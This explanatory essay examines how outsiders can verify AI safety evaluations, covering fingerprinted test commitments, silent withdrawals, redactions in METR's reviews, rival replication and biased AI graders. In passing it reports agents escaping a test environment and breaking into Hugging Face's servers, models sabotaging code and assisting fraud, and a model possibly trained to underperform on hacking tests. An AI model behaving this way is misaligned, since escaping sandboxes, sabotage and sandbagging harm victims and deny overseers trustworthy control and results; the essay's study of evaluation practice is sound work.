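A difference between the tested model and the released one doesn't prove that anyone cheated. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final version and available earlier, but says the definition of "similar" is still an open question. A fingerprint is too strict a test of similarity, because any further training, however harmless, changes it completely. Comparing scores is less strict, but could miss a change that affects only one rare and dangerous ability.

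### One test from commitment to public check

Suppose Calder writes 800 questions about finding flaws in code, all of which a computer can mark, and randomly sets 400 aside for later. The test could then go as follows:

1. On 1 June, Calder publishes fingerprints of its plan, its scoring program and each of the other 400 questions, with a random value added to each file. The plan allows one scored run.
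2. On 3 June, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights it intends to release.
3. On 10 June, both sides start an enclave at a cloud company with no stake in the result and check its attestation against software they have reviewed.
4. They upload their encrypted files. The enclave computes the fingerprints again and stops if any of them differs from the published ones.
5. Heron answers 212 of the 400 questions correctly (53%). The chip signs a record of the score and the fingerprints, and the enclave sends it to a public log.
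6. A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those from 1 and 3 June. A public random draw then picks ten questions, which Calder reveals with their random values.
7. In July, an anonymous buyer asks the public version of Heron the 400 questions that Calder set aside. It answers 204 correctly (51%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

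If the developer had uploaded a different model on 10 June, the enclave would have stopped at step 4. But the developer could have planned the swap earlier and published the fingerprint of a weaker model on 3 June. All the fingerprints would then have matched, and only the purchase in July could have revealed the swap.

### Cheating that leaves valid records

Each technique confirms something specific, and Calder or the developer could still cheat in other ways.

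| Technique | What an outsider can confirm | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash commitment | Nobody has changed the file since its fingerprint appeared | Calder used a different file |
| Attestation | The agreed software produced this score from these files | An unknown flaw in the chip, or a bad program that both sides approved |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave these answers | The developer trained the model on the questions |
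| Anonymous purchase | The public model scores about the same as the tested one | A small difference, or a later update |

None of these methods can show that the questions were fair. If Calder chose 400 questions that no model could answer, all its fingerprints would still match and the chip would still sign a score of zero. Revealing ten random questions helps only if someone competent judges whether they are reasonable.

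They also can't show that Calder made a serious effort at elicitation. The signed record can include the prompts and the token budget, but it can't include ideas that someone withheld, and neither can Calder's own records. The developer might also have trained Heron to do badly on anything resembling a hacking test, in which case the low score would accurately reflect how Heron performed but not what it can do.

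Unreported runs are hard to rule out, even with signed records. The enclaves in Schnabl's prototype keep nothing after they shut down, so they can't count earlier attempts. In the method Trask and colleagues describe, both sides must approve the code before it runs. That would stop either side from secretly making an extra run within that setup, but the two could still agree to make ten runs and publish only one.

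A custodian could make it harder to hide a run by encrypting the questions and releasing the key only after the start of the run appears in the public log. Readers would then see every run that started, including any without a published score. But this works only if nobody has an unencrypted copy, and the people who wrote the questions may well have kept one.

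## Access, redaction and the right to publish

Signed records can prove which test an evaluator ran, but the evaluator needs access to the model before the test and freedom to publish after it. Developers usually control both. A developer that has never paid Calder Labs could therefore still shape Calder's report on Heron, even if Calder stayed neutral throughout.

| What the developer does | Effect on Calder's report | What readers might notice |
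| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses access to Heron's written reasoning or to a version without safety filters | Calder misses abilities it could have found | The access Calder had, if it describes it |
| Allows only ten days | Calder runs fewer tasks and does less elicitation | Start and end dates |
| Requires approval of the text | Calder softens a finding to get the rest approved | The approval clause, if Calder publishes it |
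| Redacts evidence | Readers get a conclusion without the reasons for it | Gaps, if Calder marks them |
| Ends the relationship | No report appears, and other evaluators become more careful | Usually nothing |

METR has been unusually frank about the limits on its access. It takes no money from AI companies, but it needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or the company's internal practices.

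### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI agents working inside AI companies that February and March could have started operating without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the work went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information.
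2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. This was a notice rather than a request for approval, though METR made minor edits in response to comments.

No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But a company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, apparently even after reading METR's private report. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but METR was not required to disclose whether any others had left.

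On its website, METR lists Amazon and the other four among the companies it has piloted risk assessments with. The list gives no dates or projects, so readers can't use it to count withdrawals. Amazon may well have taken part in a separate pilot, and nothing suggests that it left this one.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It adds that the companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without triggering such a note. The report states at the top that no other redacted information was important to the conclusions, but readers can't tell from this how much the companies removed.

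METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, but it creates a bias if flattering claims don't have to meet the same standard. Suppose Calder has 20 borderline findings about Heron's developer, half of them flattering, and cuts six of the unflattering ones to avoid an argument. Readers would see ten flattering findings and four unflattering ones, which would be misleading even if all 14 were true. If Calder kept a log of every claim it cut, with the reason, a reviewer could check whether it had treated flattering and unflattering claims the same way.

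A commenter on METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This fairly describes a voluntary system, but METR has still criticised companies in public. Earlier in May, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. In October Anthropic gave METR more access than before, so the criticism doesn't seem to have lost METR much goodwill. However, one company's tolerance is weak evidence of how others would react.

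### How silent exit changes the results

Suppose 100 companies start an evaluation and 30 of them would get a bad result. If half of those 30 leave, 15 of the remaining 85 have a bad result. Readers would then see a rate of about 18% instead of 30%, even if the evaluator made no mistakes and treated every company alike.

If *p* is the share of companies that would get a bad result, and *q* is the share of those companies that leave, the share of bad results among the remaining companies is:

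p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

With a public count of withdrawals, readers could work out the lowest possible share of bad results by assuming that every company that withdrew would have done well, and the highest by assuming that every one would have done badly.

| Companies with bad results that leave | Bad results among those that remain | Possible range if readers know how many left |
| --- | --- | --- |
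| None | 30% | 30% |
| One third | 22% | 20% to 30% |
| Half | 18% | 15% to 30% |
| Two thirds | 12.5% | 10% to 30% |
| All | 0% | 0% to 30% |

Companies also leave for innocent reasons, such as a staff shortage. If five companies with good results left along with the 15 with bad ones, the published figure would be about 19% and the possible range would be 15% to 35%. The count gives readers a range that includes the true figure, but it doesn't show why any company left.

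Small pilots have the same problem. If five companies started, and each had a 30% chance of a bad result and a 50% chance of leaving after a bad result, the chance that at least one would leave is about 56%. The final report would look the same as if the companies that left had never joined.

The option to leave can also affect reports on companies that stay. Calder might tone down a finding because it expects the developer to withdraw otherwise. A count of withdrawals would not include such cases.

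Still, METR may have been right to offer silent exit in a pilot. Without it, companies that expected bad results might have refused to join, and readers would have learned even less. Suppose six of 20 invited companies would do badly. With silent exit, all 20 might join and three of the six might leave, so readers would see three bad results. Without it, all six might decline, and readers would see none. Disallowing silent exit would then be more informative only if the evaluator published which companies it had invited, because readers could ask the six why they had declined.

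Asking an evaluator's staff probably wouldn't reveal an evaluation that never led to a report. Under the confidentiality rules METR described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer has supplied a non-public model, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because people could then work out by elimination what staff do have access to. These precautions protect developers' secrets, but they also prevent outsiders from learning about unreported evaluations.

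### How the terms vary

METR had much less freedom in its first pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, on GPT-4 and Claude. It worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect the release of the models. METR also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) or test the final version. It later asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

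The terms have improved since then, but not steadily. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR could also test the model for ten business days. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published a month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and methodology but none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

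| METR's work | Access | The companies' power over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pilots | Early versions of GPT-4, without fine-tuning | Confidentiality agreements covered all findings |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and information from four companies | Redaction and silent exit, but no right of approval |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit the summary, subject to METR's sign-off |
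| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto and redaction |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks at the company | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

A veto can do harm even if the developer never uses it, because reviewers who know that the developer can block their work may write more cautiously. Readers also see only the reviews that a developer allowed, so a statement that Anthropic didn't use its veto could never appear on a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

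### A conclusion without most of the evidence

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

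Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other companies develop AI faster.

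This is a plausible reason, especially for a report about what makes AI research faster, but a developer that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same one. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see what sort of material is missing, but not whether it supports the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion, which is a good reason to want them to see the evidence.

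METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, one estimate based on test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the data. Readers can see these estimates but not all the evidence that led METR to settle near two, which makes its judgement hard to check.

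Even so, readers learned something from METR's access that they couldn't have learned from Anthropic's own report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its researchers by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its main estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

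METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the figures meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who read only the public report would have had trouble making that criticism.

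An outside reader can check redactions if shown the full text. METR did this for Anthropic in October 2025, when it read the redacted and unredacted versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR (2025) judged that the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. A government institute could check METR's November report in the same way. It would only have to confirm that each redaction fitted the stated reason, not agree with METR about the speed of research. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but the developer would have to mislead two organisations instead of one.

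Better access may make this problem more common. An evaluator working inside a company sees more evidence and can catch claims that don't match the internal record, but more of what it sees is confidential. Anthropic said in its October 2026 announcement that it can't publish some information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

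Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute. A bank auditor can compare accounts with accepted rules, but an AI evaluator often has to work out what would count as safe. Cotra warns that the field can't develop standards for this if it has to rely on judgements whose reasoning is hidden. Her argument applies even to a perfectly neutral evaluator, because other researchers can't learn from or correct reasoning they never see.

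### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator working inside a company also depends on what the company's employees are willing to explain. In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarises the first coverage, which reported allegations that the three had shared confidential information with an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but didn't say what the information was.

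According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August.

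In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

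Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but shared something it didn't cover. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may not be able to describe a leak without making it worse. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting the dispute as a breach of procedure, and the researchers in presenting it as a punishment for caring about safety. The public statements don't settle which account is closer to the truth.

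The dismissals may affect evaluations whichever side is right. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who is unsure what is allowed may now tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator might not know that anything is missing because no redaction would mark it.

A written rule would reduce this uncertainty. Before an evaluation, the developer and evaluator could agree on which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and who settles doubtful cases. If they published the rule, outsiders could tell whether a type of communication was allowed. Someone trusted by both sides would still have to examine the messages to decide whether an employee had broken the rule.

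### Remedies and their costs

**Publishing the contract terms** is probably the easiest remedy. Calder could publish the clauses on access, approval, redaction and withdrawal without revealing anything about Heron. Evaluators could then compare terms and ask for the best ones any developer had accepted. The main drawback is that a developer may refuse terms in public that it would have accepted in private. Published terms also can't cover informal pressure, such as an employee's remark that the next evaluation depends on how this one goes.

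If evaluators publicly listed each engagement when it began, readers could see which reports never appeared, as they can with missing studies in a trial registry. Developers could reasonably object that an entry for an unreleased model would reveal their plans. Evaluators could instead publish each entry after a fixed delay, whether or not the evaluation had finished. Or they could assess whole companies at regular intervals, as METR designed the Frontier Risk Report to do, so that an entry such as "Anthropic, spring 2027" wouldn't reveal when a new model was coming.

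The evaluator could then mark each entry as published, declined or withdrawn. In a field with so few developers, a count of withdrawals would often identify the company that left, even without its name. A company that left for innocent reasons might suffer for it, so it should be able to add an explanation. It would also help if the deadline for withdrawing came before the company saw any results. A company could still withdraw because its own tests had gone badly, but it couldn't wait to see the evaluator's findings first.

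Redaction statements already exist, but they differ in what they cover. After METR published its report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none had affected the conclusions. The list took only a few lines and gave readers more information than a statement that nothing important was missing.

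A standard statement could give the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether the evaluator would have reached the same conclusion without the hidden evidence. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recognises that disclosure practices vary and proposes general principles to make evaluations easier to interpret and compare. A standard can't remove every difficulty, though. METR found it hard to describe some of its November redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

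Defined access levels would help readers see what an evaluator meant by "independent assessment". One scale might run from the public model, to an unreleased model with visible reasoning, to internal documents and interviews, to access close to an employee's. Each report would state the level of access and how long it lasted. METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 and its eleven weeks inside Anthropic would be at different levels. But a developer could grant the highest level and still keep the most awkward documents somewhere the evaluator doesn't look, so the evaluator should list what it asked for and didn't get, as well as what it received.

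A legal right of access would do the most to reduce evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill, because a developer couldn't shut out an evaluator that had published a harsh report. The law would also have to protect publication, or developers could let evaluators in and then redact the findings. But developers might treat the legal minimum as a maximum and stop offering the deeper access that some now give voluntarily.

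## Replication by rival evaluators

If a law gave Calder Labs a right of access to Heron, it could give Calder's competitors the same right. One of them could then repeat the evaluation and publish its result, and outsiders would learn whether Calder's result holds. If that competitor had reasons to want a different answer, outsiders would also learn something about Calder's neutrality.

### What a rival's agreement is worth

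Suppose three evaluators could test Heron. Two are on good terms with its developer, and the third belongs to a competing developer that would gain if Heron looked dangerous. The percentages below are invented, but they reflect how each evaluator would be biased.

| Report | Chance if Heron is harmless | Chance if Heron is dangerous | Effect on the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly evaluator reports "harmless" | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for harmless |
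| Rival reports "harmless" | 70% | 5% | 14 to 1 for harmless |
| Friendly evaluator reports "dangerous" | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 for dangerous |
| Rival reports "dangerous" | 30% | 95% | 3.2 to 1 for dangerous |

After one friendly report, a reader who began at even odds would be 66% confident that Heron is harmless. A second friendly report would raise this to at most 78%, and to less if both evaluators were lenient for the same reason. If the second report came from the rival instead, the reader would be 96% confident. The rival's report alone would make the reader 93% confident.

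Opposed interests help much less when each evaluator reports the result that suits it. If the friendly evaluator found Heron harmless and the rival found it dangerous, the reader would be only about 62% confident that it is dangerous, and would still need to work out why the two disagree.

### Re-scoring, re-running and changing the method

A rival can check Calder's work in several ways, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they expose.

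| What the rival does | What it needs | What it can catch | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-scores Calder's saved transcripts | The transcripts and marking guide | Careless or slanted marking | Problems with the runs themselves |
| Re-runs Calder's test | The questions, the settings and the same version of Heron | Invented results and lucky runs | Faulty questions, or a token budget that was too small |
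| Tests the same claim by a new method | Access to Heron, and time to build a test | A badly chosen test | Assumptions that both evaluators share |

Random back-checks already involve some re-scoring and re-running, but usually only on a sample. Re-running an evaluation also depends on good documentation. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of AI institutes agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that reports should let others replicate the results.

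A re-run, like a back-check, repeats the faults of the original test. Before June 2026, many evaluators could have run FrontierMath and agreed on a score without noticing the errors that Epoch AI later fixed. Agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence because the same fault is less likely to affect both. When the methods disagree, the result is harder to interpret because they may have measured different things.

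### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

These evaluations examined how models tend to behave, such as whether they invent facts or put their operator's rules above a user's demands. They did not test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons, because it knew its own models better and had adapted its tests only slightly.

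OpenAI's results were mixed for both companies:

- On conflicts between the operator's rules and a user's demands, the Claude models did slightly better than o3.
- On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, the Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini. One of these tests put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised versions.
- On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and invented more.
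- On tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures on the 60-question test and concluded that most of their reasoning models' lead over Claude came from errors by the automated grader. This admission and the result on conflicting instructions are the most believable parts of the report because both went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

The exchange also led a model's developer and a competitor to some of the same findings through different tests. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more open to misuse. The admission hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because it had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out.

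Later cross-company testing has been less symmetrical. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The researchers came from Anthropic, AISI and two other organisations. AISI's involvement gives some protection against favouritism towards Claude, but no competing developer took part.

### Could the gap be chance?

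Suppose a rival finds that Heron completes 60 of 100 break-in tasks, while Calder finds that it completes 50 of 100 different tasks of the same kind. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.07

The gap of 10 percentage points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, each evaluator would need about 385 tasks. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,560 each.

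Evaluators who use the same tasks can learn more from fewer tasks, because only the tasks on which their results differ matter. Suppose their results differ on 14 of 100 shared tasks, and Heron succeeds only for the rival on 12 of those and only for Calder on 2. The gap is still 10 points, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. If the results differed on 40 tasks and split 25 to 15, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so it would again be a plausible explanation.

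Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, with its own runs for one leading model from each of eight developers. The largest gap was 2.8 points, about one standard error. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch's. Seven coin tosses would produce at least six heads about 6% of the time, so developers may tend slightly to publish their better runs. But the seven scores were only 1.1 points higher on average, too little to mislead anyone much.

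An earlier gap was harder to dismiss. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings, but noted that the exact cause is hard to find because testers often don't publish their prompts.

### Why Epoch's score for o3 was lower

The released version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had announced 25% in December. With 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's, the gap is about four standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation, and at least three other things differed between the tests.

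Epoch used a later version of the test, but that can't explain the whole gap if the later version included all 180 earlier problems. A model that solved 25% of those would have solved 45, so it would have scored about 16% on the full set of 290 even if it failed the other 110.

ARC Prize, which had tested the December version of o3 on its own puzzles, said the released version was a different model, tuned for use in products. An OpenAI employee also said the company had optimised the release for speed and everyday use.

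OpenAI had announced its best figure, which came from a version that used a lot of computing for each question. In December it had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. ARC Prize found that extra computing raised scores on its puzzles too, though by less. The December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limits.

Both scores were probably accurate. OpenAI tested an expensive early version, and Epoch tested the version customers would get. OpenAI still put the flattering score in its headline, and buyers learned only from an outside test that the product did much less well. Epoch published its low score even though OpenAI had commissioned the test, which counts in favour of Epoch's neutrality.

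Differences in method can have even larger effects than this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results that ARC Prize obtained for the same model on the same test. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software through which the model plays) and 98.6% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. If two companies had published these figures separately, many readers would have suspected one of cheating.

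Epoch AI found that changing the software that runs a model as an agent could shift scores on a coding test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also got different scores for the same open model when different companies hosted it, and some of those companies' services returned errors or cut answers short.

Two evaluators can trace a gap between their scores by swapping one setting at a time. If Calder's score for Heron rises from 50% to 58% when Calder uses its rival's prompts, the prompts account for 8 points of a 10-point gap. The evaluators can then swap budgets and re-score each other's transcripts.

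### Honest analysts with the same data

Evaluators can disagree even when they have the same data and no stake in the answer. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant link. Estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from slightly lower than those of lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high, with a median of 1.31 times.

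The teams chose different statistical models and accounted for different factors, such as a player's position. Their expertise and prior beliefs did little to explain the spread in their results. Two teams picked at random had a 44% chance of disagreeing about whether the link was significant, and it would have been a mistake to accuse either of bias because of that disagreement.

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued in 2021 that much of the spread arose because the question was vague, so the teams were answering slightly different questions. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, because a vague question is easier to fix than an analyst's judgement. If Calder and its rival agreed beforehand on what "can break into company networks" means, they would have fewer innocent reasons to disagree.

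### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of AI institutes has published three joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covered safety in several languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents in 2025.

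In the cyber part of that exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks. They began from a shared baseline, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each institute changed different settings. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how much the settings matter than of how far the institutes' results would differ if they worked separately.

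Most settings mattered less than the testers expected. The choice of task set had the largest effect, while changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main analysis. More randomness in the models' answers hurt one model but not the other. Doubling the token limit barely helped either model. In AISI's later cyber tests, however, a higher limit raised performance considerably, so an evaluator can't assume that a limit high enough for one model will be high enough for the next.

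In one set of 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures across repeated attempts at the same task in 39 tasks, and the other model did in 45. Two institutes that ran each task once could therefore disagree about many tasks without either making a mistake. Uncertainty about the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. More attempts reduce the effect of luck on each task's result, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

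How an evaluator scores a run can matter as much as how it conducts one. Singapore AISI reports that in a smaller joint test by Singapore and South Korea, agents sometimes completed their tasks while mishandling data. An institute that scored only task completion would have reached a more reassuring verdict than one that also looked for leaks.

A joint report can name more institutes than ran separate checks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the three exercises, although both may have chosen other work.

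The institutes also shared code, including an American version of one of the task sets, so a single bug could have affected all three that ran it. They are colleagues trying to improve their methods, which is useful, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals would be.

### Looking for bias in what remains

When chance and known differences in method don't fully explain a disagreement, the rest may come from bias or from a difference in method that nobody has noticed. As with mismatched back-checks, a pattern is stronger evidence of bias than a single case. If Calder and its rival had ten unexplained disagreements and nine suited both evaluators' interests, chance would produce a pattern at least that lopsided only about 1% of the time.

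Two developers that run similar tests on each other's models can also separate favouritism from strictness. Suppose the scores came out as follows:

| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's testers | 80% | 70% |
| B's testers | 66% | 72% |

Company A's testers scored their own model 10 points above Company B's, while Company B's testers scored theirs 6 points above Company A's, a 16-point difference between the two comparisons. B's testers are stricter overall, but that affects both models and so doesn't explain the difference.

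Developers improve their models against their own tests, so a model may actually do better on its maker's tests even if the evaluator is neutral. A developer's tests can also be harder for its own models. In the 2025 exchange, human testers had built OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions from attacks that worked on OpenAI's models, which probably made it harder for those models than for Claude. Running each company's tests on models from a third developer, in which neither company has a stake, would help show whether the tests are unusually hard or easy.

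### AI models as graders

An AI model that marks answers may favour its own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models including GPT-4 rated their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. The models could also recognise their own writing better than chance, and training them to do so more accurately strengthened the preference.

The favouritism extends to related models. In 2025 Dawei Li and colleagues found that AI graders preferred models trained on text generated by the grader or a closely related model, much as Claude did in the simulation in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. That year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. These experiments used models that are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

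A model may prefer its own answers because they are correct. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 on questions with checkable answers. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct, but they also showed the preference in cases where they were wrong. Dangerous-capability evaluations often lack a checkable answer, which makes it harder to distinguish a justified preference from bias.

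A grader can also treat models unequally because it misreads one company's style. OpenAI found that its automated grader made mistakes on every model but more often on Claude. In one test, a landlord wanted a polite excuse for rejecting disabled and elderly tenants. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, and the grader marked this as safe. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Opus 4 had helped with discrimination.

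Using a grader from another company is an inexpensive check. Calder could remove model names from its transcripts, have models from two companies mark the transcripts separately, and ask people to settle disagreements. People should also mark a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree, because errors the graders share won't show up as disagreements. Two graders that are each wrong on 10% of 400 answers will both be wrong on about four if their errors are independent, but on 40 if they make exactly the same errors.

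Human markers shouldn't see the AI graders' verdicts before reaching their own. In the fraud and data-leak part of the institutes' third joint test, two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then marked it with the models' verdicts available for reference. This may have made the people agree with the models more often. Even so, Adan and colleagues note that the models' grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the two models supported only English, according to its developer.

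High agreement can also arise by chance when most answers are safe. If 90% of answers are safe, two graders who each marked a random 90% as safe would agree on 82% of them. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often the graders agree on the unsafe answers.

### Objections to relying on rivals

Rival developers that test each other may both hold back, because each knows that a harsh report could bring one in return. OpenAI and Anthropic published faults in each other's models, but outsiders can't tell what either left out. Even developers that compete for customers may share an interest in convincing governments that their models are safe, which would make their agreement about safety weaker evidence. It would be more convincing if an evaluator funded by people who fear AI also found a model harmless.

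Rival evaluators may also share blind spots, even if they don't coordinate, because they read the same papers, hire from the same companies and use the same public tools. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, so adding a grader model from a second company may help less over time.

A rival can also gain from a harsh finding. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra compared the model with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest section of FrontierMath. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that the score listed for Fable fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours and later rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%.

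These changes amount to only a few answers, because that section has just 41 private problems. The three figures for Fable correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and one standard error is about 6 points, so different runs could easily produce all three. OpenAI said it made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate, and some other changes to the page favoured Anthropic's models. Forlini also writes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards rather than OpenAI's own tests. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of bias. But readers shouldn't have needed an internet archive to discover the changes, and a dated note explaining each one would have let them judge the reasons.

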